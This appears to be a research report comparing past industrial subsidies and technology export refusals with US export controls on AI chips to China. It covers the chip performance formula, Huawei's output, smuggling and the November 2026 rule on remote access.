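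### Which conditions recur?

| Condition | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Supported firms face real competition | Lawrence and Weinstein on imports; Aghion and colleagues on Chinese subsidies | Several studies |
| Money goes to productive firms, whatever their political weight | Beason and Weinstein; Branstetter, Li and Ren; the shipbuilding study | Several studies, mostly of cases where this did not happen |
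| Research partners have related technology | Branstetter and Sakakibara | One large study |
| Access to foreign technology | Goldberg and colleagues on the history of chip making | One study, covering many countries |
| Support ends | Lane | One study |
| Firms must export | Histories of Korea; Lawrence and Weinstein found no effect | Disputed |
| The technical target is known | Comparison of cases | No measured test |

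The argument for tying state support to exports, known as export discipline, is that foreign customers will refuse bad products even when firms can persuade ministers to keep lending. Historians of Korea such as Alice Amsden give it much of the credit for the country's industrial growth. But Lawrence and Weinstein found that exporting did not speed up productivity growth in Japan, Korea or the United States, and Lane did not separate the effect of export discipline from that of cheap credit. Exports may still help officials identify which firms deserve support, but none of these studies tested that.

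The evidence for exit rules, which set when subsidies end, is weaker than their popularity suggests. Korea's industries kept their gains after the support stopped, so they did not need permanent subsidies. But Korea had no exit rule. Its industrial drive ended because President Park was assassinated, and nobody knows whether he would otherwise have ended it.

A known target is the most intuitive condition for success, and the Japanese cases fit it, since MITI's chip project had one and ICOT did not. But Branstetter and Sakakibara found that consortia did better on basic research, where the target is least clear. Both could be true if a known target helps firms sell products while basic research helps them learn, but this is a guess.

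### How far do ships and steel speak to AI?

In steel, ships and memory chips, buyers know what they want and a latecomer can see exactly what the leader has built, so cheap credit is a large part of what the latecomer lacks. Chip factories and data centres are similar enough that the Korean and shipbuilding results should apply to them reasonably well, including the warning against paying for too many new entrants.

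These findings apply much less to frontier models. Nobody can say what the best model of 2029 will look like, so planners have no equivalent of Japan's old plan to follow. A shipyard's costs fall as it builds more ships, but a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so making more copies does not make new models cheaper to develop. A lead in frontier models also lasts months, while Korea's gains took a decade to show. An evaluation of today's AI subsidies on that timescale would arrive in the mid-2030s.

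The consortium results may be more relevant to AI research, and they are not encouraging for joint work among the leading developers. Those firms have closely related technology, which should help, but they also sell competing products to the same customers. Joint work on safety tests or model security would be easier because the firms don't compete to sell these, just as SEMATECH's members could agree about equipment because they didn't compete to sell it.

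Korea's steel makers could buy the machinery they needed abroad, and their government waived the import duty on it. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think China has struggled to reach the frontier, despite policies much like those of Korea and Taiwan, because it had less access to foreign technology than those two American allies.

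## What happened when states were refused technology before 2022?

Before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, governments had refused computers, processors or chip-making chemicals to the Soviet bloc, France, India, China and South Korea. None of these buyers gave up on the technology. Their setbacks ranged from almost nothing to many years, and the Soviet Union's own decisions caused much of its setback.

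People who argue about such refusals often confuse three effects. Delay is the extra time a buyer needs to get what it wanted. Substitution is what the buyer does instead, such as making the product itself or finding another seller. Lost sales are the income that the refusing country's firms give up. Suppose a laboratory was refused a $10 million machine in 2000 and finished building its own in 2003. The delay is three years, the substitution worked, and the lost sale is $10 million, plus any later orders that go to the new domestic maker. The home-built machine does not prove that the refusal failed, since a three-year delay may have been the aim, or that the refusal led to the machine, since the laboratory may have been building one anyway.

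### The Soviet bloc copies IBM

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and from 1958 the lists covered computers. Some sales still went through, and *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) describes the conditions a seller might have to meet, such as limiting the machine's capacity, reporting how the buyer used it, or keeping its own staff on site.

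Soviet computing was falling behind for domestic reasons. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) argues that Soviet leaders chose to keep their distance from Western computing. They restricted their specialists' travel, and if the armed forces had pressed for better transistor computers, they could have had them before 1964. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of their main military and industrial model over about 15 years, while IBM made more than 14,000 machines of a single series between 1960 and 1963.

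By the mid-1960s Soviet planners wanted computers to help run the economy. IBM had just released the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that ran the same programs, so an office could move to a larger model without rewriting its software. The Soviet Union and its East European allies decided to build their own series, called Ryad, that ran the same instructions. This gave them a proven design and access to software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars.

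Cappiello argues that looser controls helped bring about this decision. In 1967 the United States began to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe, and on 30 December that year the Soviet leadership passed a resolution that prioritised foreign designs over domestic research. But Holland, writing in 1974 in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that almost ten years earlier a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision to follow the System/360. Looser controls may have helped the planners overrule the scientists and officers who objected to copying, but they probably did not prompt the original decision.

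Soviet bloc factories began producing the first Ryad model, a copy of IBM's System/360, in 1972, about seven years after the original appeared. Goodman found that the copying took as long as IBM's original work. CoCom could not keep IBM's software out of the bloc, because IBM had thousands of customers and several East European countries had legally bought System/360s. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) estimated that the bloc was about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It projected that the bloc's machines of the late 1980s would match Western ones of the early 1970s, a gap of 15 years or more.

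A Polish computer gives a rough idea of how much Soviet computers would have gained from better chips. According to Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, Polish engineers built their ES-1032 with chips from the American firm Texas Instruments, while the Soviet ES-1022 used Soviet versions that were about half as good. The Polish machine did 180,000 operations a second, compared with 80,000 for the Soviet one, and its main unit took up one cabinet instead of three. However, the Soviet military forbade foreign parts that had no Soviet equivalent, so the Soviet Union imposed part of this handicap on itself.

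IBM's representatives discussed working with the Soviet radio ministry in the mid-1970s, but the American government would not approve, and the talks ended in 1979 after the war in Afghanistan began. The Soviet bloc did get other Western help. A French company helped build a $55 million circuit-board plant in Minsk, and Hungary's Ryad model was based on a small French computer that was itself a licensed American design.

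Leese (2023) presents the computer embargo as part of a successful American strategy against the Soviet Union. The embargo probably did widen the gap in chips, but it explains much less of the trouble Soviet users had with the computers they did have. Factories had to meet quotas for the number of machines they built and had little reason to care about customers. Replacing a faulty part took hours or days in the United States but could take a year in the Soviet Union. One institute in Uzbekistan ran its Ryad computer for three hours a day, against a norm of 15, in a room with no air conditioning, where an IBM machine would also have overheated.

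### France and the bomb

The United States refused computers to France, an ally, for a narrower reason. A directive of April 1964, cited in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, ruled out sales that would directly help to build a strategic nuclear force not committed to NATO. President de Gaulle was building such a force, so Washington refused his weapons designers large computers, including Control Data's 6600, then the fastest in the world.

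In 1966 de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. The refusal was one motive. Another was that the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, so France risked depending on American firms for its office machines as well. The plan merged smaller firms into a new company, CII, which began by making an American design under licence. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, finds that ministers wanted to avoid an "arsenal" system, in which the state runs an industry as it runs weapons production, but ended up with one.

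CII sold medium-sized computers but never replaced the machine that Washington had refused. In the mid-1970s Kissinger was still asking President Ford to rule on the sale of a Control Data 7600 for the same weapons programme. He wrote that the French attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to it. In 1976 the French government merged CII with Bull, which by then was mostly owned by the American firm Honeywell.

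Nobody can say how much the refusal slowed France's work on the hydrogen bomb. France tested its first in August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic bomb. China took less than three years with weaker computers, so France's slowness probably had other causes too.

### India builds its own supercomputer

In the mid-1980s India wanted a Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer, to forecast the weather. American officials worried that it could also help India design nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States held up the sale and eventually sold India a less powerful machine. *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by the Indian government's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, calls this a denial, while a paper from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization mentions only "delays", and both are partly right.

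India set up C-DAC in 1988 to build a machine with a peak speed of a billion calculations a second. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991. According to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), the work took 300 person-years and cost 370 million rupees, while an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million. C-DAC's engineers linked many slower processors, which they could buy from the British firm Inmos, rather than trying to make one as fast as Cray's.

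Peak speed overstates what a computer of this kind can do, because it adds up the speeds of all the processors and a program rarely keeps them all busy. Still, by the mid-1990s C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs, four of them abroad. Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the outcome "vindicates our policy". In a press report reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), he compared India's own machine to a home-made pistol and the Cray to an assault rifle. By that standard, the refusal worked if it kept India on weaker equipment, which it probably did for some years.

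The refusal explains PARAM better than it explains any of the other substitutes, since the UNIDO paper gives the wait for the Cray as the main motive. It also protected Indian computer makers much as an import ban would have. When Cray returned in the mid-1990s under looser rules, C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, complained that the Americans "don't want the supercomputer industry to develop here". The buyers Washington had most wanted to constrain were India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research body. *Fray over Cray*, the Down To Earth article that quotes Bhatkar, reports that both had built their own supercomputers for strategic use.

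### Why the speed limits kept rising

After CoCom closed in 1994, the United States went on controlling computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, Russia and India. According to GAO (1998), exporters needed a licence to sell computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to military buyers in these countries, but not to civilian ones. The limit for third-tier countries rose to 28,000 in August 2000 and later to 85,000, and in January 2002 the president announced a rise to 190,000. That was 27 times the civilian limit of 1996, which means the limit doubled about every 15 months over six years.

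Improvements in ordinary commercial machines forced these changes. Processors got faster and makers of business servers put more of them into each machine, so a limit meant for supercomputers soon covered equipment that any large company might buy. IT World Canada's *GAO* reports that the Bush administration expected servers with 32 Intel processors to flood the market in early 2002. Buyers could also connect small computers into a cluster. With the limit at 28,000, a laboratory could buy twenty machines rated at 5,000 each without a licence, for a theoretical total of 100,000.

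GAO questioned the case for loosening the controls. In 1998 it found in *Export Controls* that American makers had lost no sales in the third tier to foreign competitors, and that Russian, Chinese and Indian machines were believed to be limited. In 2002 it concluded in another *Export Controls* report that the administration had justified the latest rise in the control threshold mainly by how easy such computers were to get. Easy availability is a good reason to expect a control to fail, but GAO was right that officials still needed to work out what a rival's armed forces could do with the faster machines, as they had been asked to do.

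### Intel's processors and China's supercomputers

Export controls on named buyers, unlike limits on computer performance, don't need to be revised as commercial machines get faster. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* reports that the department linked their computers to "nuclear explosive activities". The department had told Intel in August 2014 to apply for a licence, and then refused the application.

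The institutions had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest publicly known computer, with 3.1 million Intel processor cores, according to The Register (2015). Unnamed sources cited in TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* said that its owners had planned to double its peak speed in 2015 to 110 petaflops (110 million billion calculations a second). After the refusal, they designed their own accelerator chips, and the upgraded machine entered the world rankings in 2018 with a peak of about 100 petaflops. The refusal therefore delayed the upgrade by about three years, but the machine came close to its planned speed.

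Most people who call the refusal a mistake point to the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer in the city of Wuxi that took first place in the rankings in June 2016 with processors designed in China. It reached 93 petaflops on the standard test, nearly three times Tianhe-2's result. Electronics360's *Intel Blocked From Supplying Chinese Supercomputer* (2015) had predicted that the refusal would stimulate Chinese processor development, and TaihuLight seemed to confirm this within 14 months.

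The refusal cannot have started the Sunway project, because a new processor takes years to design and an earlier chip from the same family was already running a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. It may have brought the project money and customers. TaihuLight's ranking also overstated its usefulness. Like much scientific work, a second test depends more on moving data in and out of memory, and on that test TaihuLight was slower than Tianhe-2.

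TOP500 reports that Intel had sold the original Tianhe-2 parts at a discount of nearly 70 per cent, so Intel may have lost less than the size of the order suggests. In 2021 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added the Wuxi centre and Sunway's chip company to the Entity List.

### Japan, South Korea and three chemicals

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese firms in wartime, Japan tightened its export controls on three materials that Korean chip and display makers needed: photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits; hydrogen fluoride, which etches them; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film. Japan still allowed the exports, but exporters now needed individual licences where a bulk licence had been enough, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures*.

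Korea looked very exposed to Japan's export controls. It bought 94 per cent of its imported polyimide, 92 per cent of its imported photoresist and 44 per cent of its imported hydrogen fluoride from Japan, according to the Daily Star's *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history*. But Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, found a large fall in Japanese exports to Korea only for hydrogen fluoride, the material of the three for which Korea depended least on Japan. Korean firms expanded production quickly, and by January 2021 Soulbrain had doubled its planned output of high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride and SK Materials was making the gas, according to ETNews.

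South Korea's imports of photoresist and polyimide from Japan rose in 2020, during a boom in Korean chip making. Japan had kept granting licences, and in December 2019 it restored bulk licences for some photoresist sales (Shilov 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*). The episode therefore shows how fast Korea could replace hydrogen fluoride, but not how long its chip makers would have lasted without Japanese photoresist. Japan as a whole lost little. In an earlier version of their study, Makioka and Zhang found that Japanese producers sold more hydrogen fluoride to the United States and that Japan's output of chip-related products did not fall.

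### The cases compared

| Buyer | What it could not freely get | Substitute | Time taken | Quality | What the refusal explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc | Western computers and chips | Ryad copies of IBM machines | About 7 years after IBM | Well behind, and slipping further | Part of the lag, mostly in chips |
| France | Largest American computers, for weapons work | CII's computers | No equivalent after about 10 years | Adequate only for smaller machines | Part of the motive for Plan Calcul |
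| India | Cray X-MP | PARAM 8000 | 3 years | High peak speed, harder to use | Most of the decision to build it |
| China | Intel processors | Own chips for Tianhe-2 | About 3 years | Close to the planned speed | The delay to Tianhe-2, but not the start of Sunway |
| South Korea | Easy licences for three chemicals | Domestic hydrogen fluoride | Under 2 years | Good enough for chip makers | The fall in one import out of three |

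### Who lost the sales?

The best-known estimate of lost sales is Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a consultant's study for the National Academies published in 1987. It put the cost of American controls in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Lost sales to communist countries made up only $1.4 billion of this, and lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion. Western customers could avoid American suppliers because American rules were stricter and more complicated than those of other CoCom members. Finan also found that the costs came mostly from controls on less sensitive goods, which rivals elsewhere could supply, and that the security benefits came mostly from controls on a few highly sensitive ones.

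Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of the controls, denounced the study. Some criticism of it is fair, because its total counts some lost profits as well as the lost sales that would have produced them. Lost sales also overstate the harm to a whole economy. If a firm loses a $10 million order and its staff and machines then make $9 million of other goods, the country is only $1 million worse off. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* therefore treats the economic cost as usually a fraction of lost sales. Its range for the late 1990s, from $500 million to $14 billion, is too wide to be of much use. The range also leaves out the longer-term harm when customers switch permanently to other suppliers.

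### What made refusal bite

Refusals hurt most when few firms could supply the product and their governments agreed to withhold it. Japan had perhaps 90 per cent of the world market for photoresist and could have hurt Korea badly by stopping sales, but it chose not to. Korean firms were close enough to making hydrogen fluoride of the required purity that they could take over its supply. The American refusals were less effective because the supplier governments did not all agree. The Soviet Union got its circuit-board plant with French help, and India could build a parallel computer from British processors.

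Rapid technical change can help or hurt states that refuse to export technology. A buyer that copies one design falls further behind as the original maker develops newer ones, as happened to the countries that built the Ryad computers. But the same progress brings ordinary servers up to the performance of earlier supercomputers, and an export limit that officials do not raise then mostly loses sales for their own exporters.

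Production skill is also much harder to acquire than a design. The CIA found that Soviet factories had the circuit diagrams for Texas Instruments' chips and first tried to copy the chips exactly, but ran into production problems and had to change the design. In 1980 the CIA estimated that Soviet methods of forming circuits on silicon were five to seven years behind American ones.

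## What have export controls on AI chips done to China?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them, and since December 2024 it has also restricted the fast memory those chips need. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute in 2026 as Nvidia, the American market leader. But Chinese firms have bought weaker chips legally, smuggled in better ones and rented others abroad, and their models trail American ones by months. People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about whether the controls help the United States, mainly because they expect different things to happen after about 2028.

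### How the Commerce Department scores a chip

The first rule, in October 2022, looked at how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on two of its products and went on selling them to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link test and adopted the present formula for total processing performance (TPP):

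TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second. In each step, the chip multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Neural networks consist mostly of these steps. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually do about twice as many steps with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score for both.

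The department also divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres to get its performance density. A chip for data centres needs a licence for China if it meets any of these conditions:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 1,600, with a density of at least 5.92
- TPP from 2,400 to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to 5.92
- TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 to 5.92

The table applies the formula to the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and the H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 rule.

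| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-and-add steps a second, 8-bit | about 990 trillion | about 148 trillion |
| TPP | 2 × 990 × 8 = 15,840 | 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 19.5 | 2.9 |
| Result under the formula | Licence needed | No licence needed |

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) was just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 limit. Its density was also just under 3.2, the level at which a lower TPP limit would have restricted it.

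The density test stops chipmakers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could wire four together. But each quarter would still have a density of 19.5, so the second condition would apply.

The formula leaves out memory speed. The H20's memory delivers about 4 terabytes of data a second, more than the H100's 3.35. Inference, which means using a trained model to answer users' questions, often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the H20 was much better at it than its score suggests.

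### The limits on tools and memory

The controls on chipmaking tools are meant to stop China from making such chips itself. Since October 2022 American suppliers have needed a licence to equip or service Chinese factories that make advanced processors, DRAM or flash memory. The rule covers processors with the three-dimensional transistors used at 16 nanometres and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or less, and flash memory with 128 layers or more.

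The most important tool is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and the Dutch government has never licensed a sale to China. Japan and the Netherlands restricted some other tools in 2023. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker, has to print each fine layer in several passes with older machines, which is slow and costly. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million.

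High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has had its own export limit since December 2024. Makers stack DRAM chips and place the stack beside the processor, which allows many short connections between the two. Exporters need a licence for any stack that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, moves up to about 7.4 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, based on a peak of 819 gigabytes a second and an area of about 110 square millimetres.

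### Four years of revisions

| Date | Change | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools | Lost the A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | TPP and density tests replace the link test | Lost the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Limits on HBM and on more tools; 140 more organisations on the Entity List | Lost legal imports of the memory AI chips need |
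| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip sales worldwide | Would have made it harder to use chips in other countries |
| April 2025 | Nvidia told that it needs a licence for the H20 | Lost the H20 |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Kept its access to rented chips abroad |
| July–August 2025 | Licences promised for the H20, with 15 per cent of the revenue going to the US government | Could buy the H20 again |
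| December 2025–January 2026 | President Trump approves H200 sales with a 25 per cent cut; Commerce begins to judge applications case by case | Could apply for a chip far above the old limit |
| 16 November 2026 | Rule on Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad, in force from 19 November | Needs licences for large-scale remote use |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the controls as uneven but clearly tightening over the long term. The largest step in the other direction came in December 2025, when the government approved the H200. That chip has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, which makes it nearly seven times as powerful, by the government's own formula, as the chip blocked that April. But the January 2026 policy added a memory test, allowing case-by-case review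 only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

That opening has since narrowed. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported on 30 November that shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, had halted (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, had just said that Washington would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

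### How much compute does China have?

Researchers have to estimate China's compute from satellite images, company statements and chip sales. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) made such an estimate for one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building's roof shows roughly how many megawatts of computing equipment the building can hold. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts, and three of them were running. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened.

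Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) concludes that the Horinger site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equal to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90 per cent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

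Comparing the largest sites shows who can do the largest training runs in one place, but not how much computing capacity either country has in total. Cottier and Bye also found two other Chinese sites that may match or slightly exceed Horinger. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts total American capacity at roughly seven times China's. The gap in current production is much larger, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. The figures can both be right, because China's stock includes Nvidia chips that firms bought before the controls, bought legally since, or smuggled.

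Some of the gap would exist without the controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists limited capital alongside the controls as a reason why Chinese laboratories lack compute. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese firms would have bought fewer than American firms. Nobody has convincingly shown how much of the sevenfold difference is due to each cause.

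### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so the gap is wider when measured in H100 equivalents, at 880,000 to 23 million. Feith, in an article for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, of 1 to 2 per cent of American output. Feith supports the controls, but Epoch's independent estimate is not far from the one he cites, and both put Huawei very far behind.

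Memory is what limits Huawei's production. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 total by the memory each chip uses:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of Huawei's AI chips this year, including all the 910Cs, depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch rates the 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and the newer 950 at about half of one. By those ratings, the chips with foreign memory provide about two-fifths of Huawei's compute. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, and estimates that with Chinese memory alone Huawei's output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

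Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, the 950, is rated to do less arithmetic than its predecessor, the 910C. Taiwan's TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. Larger chips are more likely to contain a fault, so Epoch thinks Huawei chose smaller ones to get more working chips from each wafer. If that is right, the controls have reduced the performance of Huawei's chips as well as the number it can make.

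Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 of Nvidia's own. This works as long as there are enough chips and electricity, and China is much better supplied with electricity than with chips.

### What do Chinese developers use Ascend chips for?

Chinese chips have got much further in running AI models (inference) than in training them. According to Tao, the software project vLLM, which many developers use to run models, lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. In December 2026 the news site TechNode reported DeepSeek's statement that Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

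Prices help to explain why. By Epoch's figures, an Ascend 950DT probably costs about $20,000 and its memory moves 4 terabytes a second, while Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and its memory moves 8. The two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and training needs a great deal of arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives software as another reason to avoid training on Chinese chips. Their programming tools are unstable and poorly documented compared with CUDA, Nvidia's mature set. The paper expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for some years, though they could train on domestic ones at a higher cost. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that developers are starting to use Chinese chips for training. Meituan, a Chinese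 delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's hardware.

In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. This is now partly true for inference with existing models, but not for frontier training. Even Tao's article, in a newspaper with good reason to play down the gap, quotes a Chinese industry expert who thinks that the difference between top models "could persist for quite some time."

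### Smuggled chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman (2026) reports that Huang still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them on to China or was going to. That leaves open how many chips reached China through customers Nvidia trusted. One customer it trusted was Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone, which is probably true but also suits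 a company facing questions about its own checks.

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the 2024 total at 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low end would hardly matter, but 140,000 chips would have been enough to fill a site larger than Horinger is today, if all of them were H100s.

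Enforcement of the controls has had little funding. According to an opinion article in City Journal, the hardware in a single smuggling case is typically worth more than the annual enforcement budget of the Commerce Department bureau responsible. The Trump administration has asked to increase the bureau's budget by 77 per cent.

### Renting what they could not buy

Chinese firms could also legally rent restricted chips. The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

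Megaspeed put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes. Nobody knows how much compute Chinese firms rent in total. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud companies do not publish the figure and do not appear to share it with the US government. This leaves a serious gap in every estimate of China's compute, including those that make the controls look effective.

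The rule of November 2026 is the first broad attempt to close this route. The Commerce Department describes its aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Sellers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent headquartered there.

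"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or about 300 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which Cottier and Bye rate at around 2.5 H100s each. Horinger's compute is more than a hundred times the threshold. An operator can't stay under it by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the rule counts data centres that share work as one system. The comment period closes in January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting before then on the threshold and on how the rule combines data centres.

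The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer is American-owned, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories such as TSMC's. Operators who already serve Chinese firms above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule's effect depends on what sellers know, or can be shown to have known, about who will use a data centre.

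Unusually, the press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal this showed Commerce had resisted publishing the rule "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months. The day after the rule appeared, China's Ministry of Commerce objected that it interfered with normal trade.

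### What the controls cost American suppliers

The best evidence on American firms comes from a 2024 study by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors. They looked at American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These companies often dropped other Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and did not find replacements at home or in friendly countries. They lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, borrowing and employment fell. The study covers controls on many kinds of goods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI chip rules. The drop in market value also reflects the losses investors expected, which may be larger or smaller than the actual losses.

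Nvidia lost a lot of sales but kept growing. It sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the quarter before. Its data-centre compute revenue still rose 50 per cent from a year earlier, to $33.8 billion. Customers elsewhere were waiting for chips, so Nvidia could supply them with factory capacity that might have gone to China.

The effect on Chinese innovation is harder to measure, because of the same selection problem as in studies of subsidies. China increased its support for chip makers while the United States tightened the controls, and it often gave the most help to the firms on American lists. If Huawei's research or sales rose after 2022, the controls, the subsidies or both could be the cause.

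### The case that the controls hold China back in time

Supporters of the controls argue that the next few years matter most because AI systems increasingly help to design the next systems, so a country with more compute could turn a small lead into a large one. Anthropic makes this case in two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter controls give democracies a commanding lead, and in the other, looser controls leave China close behind. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that tighter controls would slow, but this does not affect whether the argument is sound.

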